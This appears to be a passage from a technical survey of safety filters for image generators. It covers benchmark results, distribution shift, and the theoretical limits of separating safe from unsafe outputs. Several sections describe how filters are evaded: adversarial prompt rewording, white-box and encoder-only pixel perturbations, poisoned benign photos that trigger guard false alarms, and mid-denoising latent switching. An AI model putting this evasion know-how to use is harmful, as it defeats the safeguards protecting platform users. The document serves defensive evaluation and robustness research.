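UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares how well filters work on real images from the web and on generated ones. The researchers used 158 unsafe keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion web images, and Lexica, a gallery of images mostly from Stable Diffusion. After they removed unclear images, 10,146 remained, with 5,060 from the web (36% unsafe) and 5,086 from generators (44% unsafe).

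The 11 unsafe categories follow an OpenAI content policy from 2022. They are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Qu and colleagues tested five conventional filters and three vision-language models, all from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Seven of the eight cover sexual content:

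| Filter | Labeled images used in training | F1, web images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | None (uses chosen phrases) | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | General model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | General model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
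| GPT-4V | General model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

MultiHeaded probably did better on generated images because its developers had trained it on 800 of them. But LLaVA improved even more without such training, so the training data can't explain every difference. Results also varied by category. GPT-4V's overall score barely changed, but its F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.712 for violence and rose from 0.605 to 0.909 for political content.

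These comparisons are rough because F1 depends on the proportion of unsafe images. In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of unsafe images and flagged 16.6% of benign ones, for an F1 of 0.53. GPT-4V missed 14.4% and flagged 42.5%, for an F1 of 0.42. These figures imply that only about 16% of the images in that category were unsafe. At the same error rates, both models would have had an F1 of about 0.75 if half the images had been unsafe. A difference in F1 between web and generated images could therefore partly reflect a different proportion of unsafe images.

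The generated images were noisier and more complex than the web images, and their CLIP features formed a separate group in a two-dimensional plot. This difference in features affects a filter's errors only if it lies in a direction that changes the filter's scores. The F1 scores can't show whether the boundary was misplaced or the filter no longer separated safe from unsafe images, because each comes from a single threshold. An AUROC for each source of images would help distinguish these two problems.

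### Paintings and grids

To find out what caused the filters' errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by their CLIP features. Many of the generated ones showed nudity or violence in an artistic style. Others were grids of smaller pictures.

The researchers then tested both explanations. They chose 40 realistic web images with sexual or violent content that the relevant filters had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and also rebuilt each one as grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 smaller pictures. After they discarded cases where the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. LAION's detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally caught fewer variants as the painting style became stronger or the grid gained cells.

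This is better evidence than the comparison of web and generated images that style and layout matter, because the content stayed the same. The sample is small, though, and includes only originals the filters had classified correctly, so any change in a filter's decision counted as a new error.

The test also contained no benign images, so it could not establish whether benign paintings score lower too. If they do, a lower threshold for paintings might have corrected the errors. Grids are more likely than paintings to lose information. If an encoder reads pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 4 by 4 grid gets only 56 by 56 pixels, which may be too few to show a small unsafe detail.

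### Retraining on generated images

Qu and colleagues trained three new classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench, using both web and generated images. The first used small networks, one for each category, on frozen CLIP features. The second used learned prompts, as Q16 does. For the third, PerspectiveVision, they fine-tuned LLaVA to judge an image against a list of categories. In some training examples, they left an unsafe image's category off the list and labeled the image safe, so that the model would learn to follow the list.

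The table gives the F1 of each classifier on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and on five outside datasets:

| Classifier | UnsafeBench | SMID | MultiHeaded's images | NudeNet's images | Self-harm | Violent behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks on CLIP features | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 | 0.954 | 0.801 | 0.740 |
| Learned prompts | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.931 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 | 0.986 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
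| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.921 |

Retraining helped considerably, since LLaVA's overall F1 on UnsafeBench was only 0.549 before fine-tuning. The score of 0.859 is the most informative about separation. With 40% of the images unsafe, it implies a total variation distance of at least 0.75 between safe and unsafe images, apart from sampling error. Four of the five conventional filters also use CLIP features, so many of their errors probably came from misplaced boundaries and narrow coverage. However, the score covers both real and generated images, and the separation could be weaker among generated images alone.

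The same networks had an F1 of only 0.365 on SMID, the collection of morally rated images used to develop Q16. Part of the drop may come from differences in labeling. Learned prompts did worse than the networks on UnsafeBench but better on four of the five outside datasets, which suggests that the networks' more flexible boundary fitted UnsafeBench too closely.

The high scores on the last three datasets are weak evidence that safe and unsafe images separate, because these datasets contain only unsafe images. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect F1 on them. PerspectiveVision's scores correspond to miss rates of about 3%, 10% and 17%, but they don't measure false alarms. On MultiHeaded's images, which come from several generators, PerspectiveVision outperformed GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues credit the generated images in its training data, but they didn't check this by training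 a version on web images alone.

### When the benign images change

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three nudity filters on 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They counted all of the art as safe.

| Filter | Censored art blocked | WikiArt nudes blocked | Pornography missed |
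|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 27.8% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, blocked the least art but missed far more pornography. Riccio and colleagues point out that it is more permissive toward nudity in general, not better at recognizing art. NudeNet separated pornography from art best at the thresholds tested. It blocked 95.8% of the pornography and 34.7% of the censored art, a difference of 61 percentage points, compared with 51 for Private Detector.

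Errors also varied with the period of the art. OpenNSFW2 blocked 50.8% of female nudes from before 1800 but 20.6% of those from 2000 onward. A service's false alarm rate could therefore rise just because historical styles became popular.

Whether a filter's boundary between safe and unsafe images is misplaced depends on the policy as well as on the images. UnsafeBench labels images by content regardless of style, so a painting of explicit nudity can count as unsafe there, while Riccio and colleagues would count it as safe. Retraining a filter to catch the painted nudity in UnsafeBench would probably increase its false alarms on their collection.

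### Newer filters and generators

Recent guards can still depend heavily on their training data. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 out of 100 on test images from LlavaGuard, the source of its training data, but only 43.6 on UnsafeBench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, scored 57.1 on the LlavaGuard images and 41.7 on UnsafeBench, so QwenGuard's specialized training gave it almost no advantage on UnsafeBench.

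The training method also matters. One version of SafeGuard-VL learned from the same data through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct judgments instead of teaching the model to copy example answers. It scored 71.8 on LlavaGuard's images and 62.4 on UnsafeBench. The full version, which also learned to describe about 100,000 potentially harmful images, scored 72.2 on UnsafeBench. This is close to GPT-4V's 2024 result and well below PerspectiveVision's, but PerspectiveVision was trained on UnsafeBench itself.

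A new generator can also change how many images are unsafe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared seven generators, judging the images with OpenAI's moderation model because it agreed best with human labels. On a set of long prompts designed to produce unsafe images, 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61.3% from Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that generates images. Stable Diffusion often failed to interpret complicated prompts and produced garbled pictures, nearly all of which the moderation model classified as safe. If a filter missed 5% of unsafe images and blocked 5% of safe ones from each generator, unsafe images would make up 2.0% of the images it released from Stable Diffusion but 7.7% of those from Janus Pro, even if the features of each class stayed the same.

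Current filters also differ in whether they flag generated images more often than real ones. In the tests by Friedrich and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.4% of real images, about a quarter of its rate for generated ones, while LlavaGuard's rate was nearly the same for both. Something about generated images may raise Llama Guard 3's scores, or the generated collection may contain more of what its policy forbids. Settling the question would require human labels for both collections.

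### Adapting a filter to a new generator or style

A filter for finished images can keep its encoder when the generator changes, but its operator should measure the error rates again. To estimate a miss rate of 5% to within about 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the operator needs roughly 460 labeled unsafe images from the new generator. If only 1% of ordinary output is unsafe, finding that many would require checking about 46,000 random images. Using prompts designed to produce unsafe images would be quicker, but those images may not represent normal use.

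Filters inside the generator take more work to adapt to a new one. Yang and colleagues had to refit FlowGuard's linear decoder for each new generator, and even then the detector transferred well to only two of the four.

How well a prompt-side defense transfers depends mostly on whether the new generator has the same text encoder. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes a defense that adds a learned prompt to make images safer. A prompt learned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained effective on version 1.5, which uses the same encoder. A filter that reads the final text embedding should also transfer, since it would receive identical features for the same prompt, but the new generator might turn that prompt into a different picture.

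Retraining a filter on images from one new generator may not prepare it for the next. Leng and colleagues retrained fake-image detectors on output from newer generators, and the improvement carried over poorly from one generator to another. Filters for unsafe content could transfer better, because a weapon looks similar whichever generator produces it, while the traces that reveal a fake can vary.

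Data for retraining the filter on a new style should include both safe and unsafe images in that style. If a developer adds only unsafe paintings, the filter can learn to treat brushstrokes as a sign of unsafe content.

### Adding a forbidden category

*SafeVision* (2025) notes that filters with fixed categories struggle with new ones. A linear filter needs a new head and labeled examples to detect a new category, and the earlier results on text embeddings suggest that a direction learned from old categories may not cover it. A guard that takes a written policy as input can receive a new rule immediately, but it may not apply the rule correctly.

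*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tested image filtering on 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every image, and the strictest forbade even a kiss. After fine-tuning on example answers under the most permissive policy, a model classified every image as safe under all five. Reinforcement learning under the same policy avoided this collapse, but it left the model's scores close to their original values and didn't teach the model to adapt to different policies.

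Song and colleagues found a similar weakness in their smaller model, PolicyShiftGuard-3B, whose F1 was 0.86 on familiar kinds of policy and 0.48 on new ones. Among general models that hadn't trained on either kind, GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 on both, Gemini 3 Flash Preview rose from 0.67 on the familiar kinds to 0.74 on the new ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.53 to 0.27. Overfitting to the training policies may therefore explain only part of the smaller model's drop.

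Image features may not separate some new categories of unsafe images from safe ones. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) examines pictures that look harmless but appear to be photographic evidence for a false claim. A generated picture of a flooded street could be misleading if the flood never happened, but acceptable as an illustration of one that did. To tell the two cases apart, the filter would need the claim that accompanies the picture and a way to check it.

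## Inputs built to mislead a filter

Someone who wants an image that the policy forbids can search for inputs on which the filter fails. They need only one such image to get through, so they may defeat a filter that is nearly always right.

### Why average accuracy says little about chosen inputs

The miss rate depends on how often ordinary unsafe images fall into the gap between the policy's boundary and the filter's. The rate can be low even if many of these images lie close to the gap. An attacker who finds the gap can choose every image from it. The filter then misses all of them, although neither the filter nor its test score has changed.

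Even a blind search can succeed. If the filter misses 1% of unsafe images and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 18% after 20 attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after 300. Suspending an account after 20 refusals would therefore help, but an attacker who learns from each result may need far fewer attempts.

Small changes to an image can also be much more effective when someone chooses them. Suppose a linear filter multiplies each of an image's $d$ values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If every value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is

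$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Random changes of size $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If the weights are about equal in size, a change of the same size chosen to move the score as far as possible moves it $\sqrt{d}$ times as far. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Neural networks aren't linear, but many behave roughly linearly over small changes, so random noise can barely affect a filter's score while a chosen change of the same size moves it a lot.

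Researchers therefore measure robust accuracy, the probability that a filter $f$ gives the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ and for every slightly altered copy of it:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

Nobody can check every possible change $\delta$, so researchers run an attack program and count the images on which it fails. A better program might succeed on some of these, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, apart from sampling error.

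### Reworded prompts

An image generator can produce nearly the same picture from many different prompts. A prompt filter therefore has to block every prompt that produces a forbidden picture, because a user needs to find only one that the filter allows.

Liu and colleagues tested several text filters and Wukong, which reads the partly denoised latent, on three kinds of reworded prompts. They used 1,000 published prompts from an attack called MMA-Diffusion and 200 each from SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell. They generated one image per prompt and used a vision-language model to label it. The table compares the AUROC on these prompts with that on ordinary I2P prompts:

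| Filter | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden words | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI's moderation model, text only | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, text only | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Latent Guard | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| AEIOU, which reads a text encoder's inner layers | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Wukong | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

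Several text filters did worse than random guessing because the attack programs had searched for prompts whose wording seems harmless but that still produce unsafe images. Reversing the filters' decisions wouldn't help, because they would then make more errors on ordinary prompts.

This selection also makes the comparison unfair to text filters. Suppose a text filter and a latent filter each miss 5% of unsafe requests, and their errors are independent. If a test includes only requests that the text filter missed, the text filter's miss rate is 100%, while the latent filter's is still 5%. Testing only requests that the latent filter missed would reverse the result.

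These attacks didn't target Wukong. An attacker trying to mislead it would have to find prompts whose latents seem benign at the tenth denoising step. Such prompts could be harder to find because the final image must still be unsafe, but an attacker might be able to exploit the fact that some details form after the tenth step.

IGD, the filter that uses predicted noise, did better on reworded prompts than on ordinary ones. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, its false alarm rate averaged 7.15% in the adversarial tests of Yang and colleagues, compared with 26.12% in the ordinary test. The adversarial tests covered only sexual content, which was probably easier to recognize than the seven categories in the ordinary test.

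A text filter can also learn to recognize known attacks. Qi and colleagues trained SafeGuider partly on adversarial prompts, and only 1.34% of new prompts from the same sources got past it. Attacks on two other open text filters succeeded 25% to 38% of the time. The low AUROCs in the table therefore don't prove that reworded prompts and benign prompts overlap in text features. The older filters' boundaries may be in the wrong place for these prompts. But SafeGuider's result doesn't cover an attacker who searches for new prompts that get past SafeGuider specifically.

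### Small changes to an image

Qu and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of seven image filters on UnsafeBench. For each filter, they drew three random samples of 500 images it had classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, about 1% of its range. Random noise of this size changed at most 0.1% of the five conventional filters' decisions. The researchers then used three attack programs that had full access to the filter and could calculate how its output depended on each pixel.

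The table gives the share of decisions that stayed correct, for real and generated images:

| Filter | One-step attack, real / generated | Most effective of the three attacks, real / generated | Published average, real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49.7% / 31.3% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 41.7% / 35.7% |
| MultiHeaded | 70.7% / 47.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 50.7% / 40.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 60.3% / 35.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 41.3% / 35.5% |
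| LAION's detector | 60.3% / 45.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 50.7% / 44.4% |
| NudeNet | 10.5% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 29.9% / 29.0% |
| LLaVA | 78.4% / 64.8% | 45.8% / 46.9% | 72.5% / 66.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 62.1% / 64.8% | 16.3% / 32.4% | 56.3% / 63.4% |

The published averages make the filters look more robust than they are. These averages include the test with random noise, so a filter that was unaffected by noise but failed under all three attacks would still score 25%. An attacker can also choose the most effective method, which reduced the robust accuracy of the five conventional filters to 0.3% or less.

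Qu and colleagues conclude that NudeNet is the most vulnerable filter, and that building on a large pretrained model such as CLIP makes a filter more robust. CLIP helped against the one-step attack, but not against the most effective attack. The one-step attack was more effective on generated images than on real ones for every filter except InstructBLIP. The conventional filters tended to be less confident about generated images, which suggests that these images lie closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

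LLaVA and InstructBLIP kept more of their decisions under attack, but the test may have been easier for them. These models answer in words, so the attack had to steer them toward a particular answer, and it had at most 100 steps. PerspectiveVision, the version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned, kept even more of its decisions, although its training included no adversarial images. It kept 92.6% on UnsafeBench under the most effective attack and 88.4% on MultiHeaded's images. Fine-tuning may have moved images away from the decision boundary, or the attack may have been too weak to reveal the model's errors.

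Robust accuracy in these tests combines misses and false alarms, but Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured them separately for LAION's detector in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. On unaltered images, the detector missed 0.4% of pornographic images and flagged 1.8% of safe ones, so the total variation distance between the two classes was at least 0.978, apart from sampling error. Despite this nearly perfect separation, a full white-box attack, which uses complete knowledge of the encoder and classifier, reduced the detector's accuracy on unsafe images to 0%.

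Keeping the classifier secret helped only somewhat. When the attack used the CLIP encoder but not the classifier on top of it, LAION's detector still missed 71.8% of the altered unsafe images. Many filters use a public encoder, so an attacker may know most of the system without access to the classifier. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports that changes designed against one CLIP-based detector also work well against others. Filters for unsafe content that share an encoder could have the same weakness.

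### Benign images that a filter blocks

An attacker can also push benign images into the unsafe region. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who posts slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes online. Other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, such as asking a service to remove the background. The service refuses the request if its guard model flags the photograph. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will write in their requests.

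The researchers tested this with benign photographs from two collections and ten realistic requests for each photograph. When each value could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the guards flagged these shares of the altered photographs:

| Guard | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| QwenGuard | 80.6% | 78.4% |
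| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With changes twice as large, the shares ranged from 75.6% to 85.9%. The guards flagged at most 0.4% of the original photographs, but the researchers had removed photographs and requests that already caused false alarms, so this figure isn't an estimate of the guards' normal false alarm rate.

LlavaGuard and PerspectiveVision are both fine-tuned vision-language models, but the attack on LlavaGuard allowed changes about three times as large and ran for far more steps. A high score under the weaker attack therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned guard would resist the stronger one.

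In a t-SNE plot of Llama Guard 3 Vision's features, ordinary benign images and unsafe images occupy different regions, but the altered benign images lie much closer to the unsafe ones. The plot may exaggerate the separation between ordinary benign and unsafe images, so the guards' decisions are better evidence. The guards usually treated the altered photographs as unsafe, although the photographs still showed ordinary scenes.

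The attacker can also influence which rule the photograph seems to break. Shi and colleagues made two guards assign between 76.7% and 80.6% of benign photographs to a chosen category, such as violent crime or sexual content. A service that suspends users for serious violations could therefore suspend someone who had only downloaded a picture.

Simple image processing gave limited protection. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 78.4% of the photographs without processing, 71.2% after JPEG compression, 67.0% after Gaussian blur, and 61.4% after averaging neighboring pixels. The attack wasn't designed to survive any of these steps, so an attacker who expected them might do better.

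Only 0.7% to 3.7% of the photographs altered to mislead one guard also misled another, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guards' different image encoders. An operator with a private guard and an unusual encoder is therefore harder to attack this way. The effect on the false alarm rate also depends on how widely the altered photographs spread. If they made up 0.1% of benign uploads and the guard flagged 80% of them, a normal false alarm rate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.18%.

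### Encoders that resist small changes

A developer can train an encoder so that small changes to an image hardly affect its features. Croce and colleagues did this with a method called FARE, which minimizes

$$L = \max_{\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \big\lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the new one and $x$ is a training image. At each step, training searches for the change $\delta$ to $x$ that moves the new features farthest from the original ones, then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. The training needs no captions or safety labels. Because the features stay close to CLIP's, the new encoder can replace CLIP in an existing system.

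The researchers tested the encoder in a simple filter that compares each image with 500 stored safe images and 500 stored pornographic ones, and gives it the label of the most similar one. They also combined this filter with LAION's detector and blocked an image if either flagged it. The attack used each filter's encoder but not its classifier or stored images, and could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels, twice the limit used in training.

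| Filter | Miss rate, ordinary / attacked | False alarm rate, ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 0.4% / 71.8% | 1.8% / 86.9% |
| Stored images with CLIP | 0.6% / 95.8% | 4.6% / 100% |
| Stored images with the robust encoder | 1.6% / 17.2% | 7.8% / 43.6% |
| LAION's detector and the robust filter joined | 0.2% / 9.0% | 10.4% / 90.7% |

The robust encoder greatly reduced the miss rate under attack, but it raised the false alarm rate on ordinary images from 4.6% to 7.8%. Joining the two filters reduced misses further and increased false alarms again. If 1% of images were unsafe, about 36% of the images that LAION's detector blocked would be unsafe, compared with 9% for the joined filter. (The separate false alarm rates add up to only 9.6%, so the published 10.4% can't be exactly right if all three filters saw the same images.)

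Whether this rate of false alarms is acceptable depends on the use. A company that collects billions of training images can do without some safe ones, as Croce and colleagues point out, but in a service that creates pictures on request, each false alarm affects a user. The rate could also be higher in practice, because this comparison left out suggestive images without nudity, which are probably the hardest to classify.

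The joined filter's miss rate of 9.0% also depends on LAION's classifier staying secret. The researchers attacked the two filters separately and counted a miss only if both attacks succeeded. This method is cautious, because a real attacker has to mislead both filters with the same image. But an attacker who also knew LAION's classifier could defeat it every time, leaving only the robust filter. Counted the same way, the miss rate would then be at least 17.2%.

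Joining filters doesn't protect against attacks that get safe images blocked, because an attacker has to mislead only one of the two filters. Under attack, the joined filter blocked 90.7% of safe images, about twice as many as the robust filter alone. An operator worried about both kinds of attack therefore can't rely on adding more filters.

### Withholding the refusal

When a filter refuses a request, the user learns that the input was on the wrong side of the filter's boundary. By trying many variations, an attacker can work out where the boundary lies. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with Disciplined Diffusion, which blurs the suspicious regions and returns the picture instead of refusing the request.

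The system's high nudity removal rates were measured on fixed sets of prompts, including two from SneakyPrompt on which Stable Diffusion's safety checker removed only about 71%. Results on fixed prompts don't show whether an attacker who could keep trying new ones would need more attempts.

An attacker may also learn a good deal from the blurring, since it shows whether the system considered the prompt unsafe and, if so, which part of the picture it objected to. As with SafeGuider, a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. But handling a suspicious request this way uses more of the operator's compute than refusing it, because the system has to generate the whole image and then search it for unsafe regions.

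### Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

A test with old attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of SAFREE, which removes an unsafe subspace from the prompt's embedding. On fixed prompts, SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe images from 44% to 21%. Another attack switched to an unsafe prompt during denoising and altered the latent, after SAFREE had already processed the original prompt. Under this attack, between 62% and 68% of the images were unsafe, about the same as without any safeguard.

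The paper's own safeguard, which checks the latent repeatedly, did better. With it, 28% of the images were unsafe when the switch came with 35 steps left to correct the problem, and 48% were unsafe when it came with 15 left.

But the miss rate of this safeguard's own probe rose as adaptive attacks took more of the defense into account. All these attacks had the same limit on the size of the changes, so the increase came from better targeting.

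An adaptive attack can still be too weak to provide good evidence, so researchers need to check the attack too. Croce and colleagues did this for their encoders in a related test of image similarity. Large enough changes always succeeded, which would not happen if the attack program were faulty. Giving the attack more steps made little difference, and a method that didn't use the model's internal calculations did no better. These checks make it less likely that the encoders only seem robust because the attack was weak. PerspectiveVision's high scores would be more convincing with the same checks.

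### Who can carry out each attack

The most effective attacks require access that an ordinary customer of a hosted image generator doesn't have:

| Attack | Access it requires | Who has that access |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a prompt | Sending prompts and seeing the results | Any customer |
| Altering an image with full knowledge of the filter | The whole filter, and control of the image file | Anyone who can submit images to a service with a public filter |
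| Altering an image with knowledge of the encoder | The encoder, and control of the image file | Anyone who can submit images, if the filter uses a public encoder such as CLIP |
| Causing false alarms for other users | The guard model, and a place to post images | Anyone, if the guard is public |
| Altering the latent during denoising | Control of the generator while it runs | The operator, or someone with their own copy |

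A customer can't normally alter a generated picture before the service's output filter checks it. The attacks on image files therefore apply mainly when users upload pictures for editing, platforms scan uploads, or companies filter web images for training. Customers can still influence a generated picture through the prompt, but with much less precise control over its pixels.

Someone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can leave the filter out instead of misleading it, so even a perfectly robust filter protects only systems whose operators choose to run it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used Stable Diffusion without any safeguard as the baseline for their tests.

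## Theoretical limits on separating a generator's outputs

When one prompt can produce both benign and unsafe images, a typical diffusion model leaves no empty gap between them. Any filter that separates the two will therefore have possible images near its boundary, which is where attackers look for inputs.

### Paths from benign to unsafe images

If the prompt is fixed and the sampler, the procedure that runs the denoising steps, adds no noise after the start, the image depends only on the starting latent $z$, so we can write it as $g(z)$. Each step consists of a neural network and simple arithmetic. Both are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output, so $g$ is continuous too. *L3DR* (2026), a paper on generating laser scans, proves a stronger property for a common sampler of this kind. If the denoising network never stretches distances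 by more than some fixed factor, then near any starting latent the whole generator has such a limit too. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and the smallest factor that works is its Lipschitz constant, $L$.

Suppose $z_0$ gives a benign image and $z_1$ an unsafe one. If we move gradually from $z_0$ to $z_1$, the image changes continuously, but its label must switch somewhere along the way. Near that point there are benign and unsafe images that differ as little as we like, apart from rounding in the computer. Encoders are continuous too, so the feature vectors also form an unbroken path. Any filter that releases the first image and blocks the last must place its boundary among images the generator can produce.

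The argument applies to one prompt at a time. Prompts consist of separate words, so there could still be a gap between the outputs of "a bowl of fruit" and those of a violent prompt. But the experiments with different seeds showed that collections such as I2P contain many prompts that produce both safe and unsafe images. A sampler that adds noise at every step doesn't avoid the problem, because we can treat all the noise as one longer input. Autoregressive generators are different because they choose between discrete tokens, so the image can change abruptly.

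A trained network is continuous, but the ideal model it approximates may not be. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) gives conditions on the data under which the ideal map from noise to images is Lipschitz. But when the data form separate parts, the ideal map can be undefined at points equally far from two of them, according to *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024). Near such points, a real network's output changes very steeply but continuously.

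### The distance to an unsafe latent

A path shows only that images near the border exist, and they could be extremely rare. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality describes how many starting latents are near the border. Let $A$ be the set of latents that lead to unsafe images, and let $A_\eta$ contain every latent within distance $\eta$ of that set. In the form that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use, the inequality is

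$$\text{if } \Pr(A) = \Phi(a), \quad \text{then } \Pr(A_\eta) \ge \Phi(a + \eta)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, $a$ is −2.33. The right-hand side reaches one half when $a + \eta = 0$, so at least half of all starting latents lie within 2.33 of one that leads to an unsafe image.

A distance of 2.33 is short compared with the length of a latent. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives an example latent size of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers. Each number has an average square of 1, so the squared length averages 16,384 and the length is about 128. The distance is 1.8% of that length, while two random latents are about 181 apart.

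To see why the distance is so short, suppose that an image is unsafe exactly when the first number in its latent exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of latents. Half of all latents have a first number above 0, and each of these needs a change of at most 2.33 to become unsafe, whatever its other 16,383 numbers are. By the inequality, no other arrangement of the unsafe latents keeps more of the remaining latents beyond any given distance from the unsafe ones.

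Making unsafe outputs rarer increases the distance only slowly:

| Share of outputs that are unsafe | Half of all latents are within | As a share of the latent's length | 99% of latents are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.0% | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.8% | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.4% | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 3.7% | 7.08 |

The change must also go in the right direction, since a step of 2.33 in a random direction typically alters the first number by only about 0.02. A customer of a hosted service can't make such a small, directed change by trying seeds, because each seed gives an unrelated latent. Even among 4 billion seeds, the latent closest to a given one would be roughly 175 away. The inequality is therefore of little use for judging what such a customer can achieve, and more useful for judging what someone who controls the latent can.

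### A theorem for smooth generators

Fawzi and colleagues extend the inequality from latents to images. They assume that images come from applying a generator $g$ to Gaussian noise, and that $g$ is smooth, in the sense that some function $\omega$ limits how far apart two images can be, given the distance between their latents. In the Lipschitz case this means

$$\lVert g(z) - g(z') \rVert \le L\, \lVert z - z' \rVert$$

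The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier. It can be any rule that assigns each image to a class. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest other output of the generator that the rule assigns to a different class. For two classes, with a share $p$ of outputs in the "unsafe" class, the theorem becomes

$$\Pr\big[r(x) \le \eta\big] \ge \Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{\eta}{L}\big) - p\Big] + \Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-p) + \tfrac{\eta}{L}\big) - (1-p)\Big]$$

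The first bracket is a lower bound on the share of outputs that are benign and have an unsafe output nearby, and the second is a lower bound on the share that are unsafe and have a benign output nearby. If the classes are equally common, at least 95% of images are within $2L$ of an image in the other class. If only 1% of images are unsafe, the bound falls to 37%.

Whether $2L$ is a small distance depends on the generator. Suppose we scale the images so that their typical length is also 128. With $L = 1$, a change of $2L$ is 1.6% of an image's length, which might be hard to see. With $L = 64$, the change is as large as the image's length, and the theorem gives no useful information.

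The theorem applies even when its rule is the content policy itself. Many benign images would then have a truly unsafe image nearby, and a filter would be right to change its decision between them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from this that if people change their judgment only after large changes to a picture, a generator of natural images can't be both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

They tested the bound on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an older kind of generator with 100 latent numbers. The table shows the distance within which the classifier's decision changed for a quarter of the images, as a share of a typical latent's or image's length:

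| Kind of change | Limit from the theorem | Ordinary classifier, 3.9% errors | Classifier trained to resist changes, 16.0% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the latent | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| Change to another generated image | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Any change to the pixels | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

Real classifiers were thus much more fragile than the theorem requires, and better training could remove part of the weakness. The limit for latents is the closest to the measured values and doesn't assume smoothness. The second row is more relevant than the third to an output filter on a hosted generator, because the filter receives only the generator's images.

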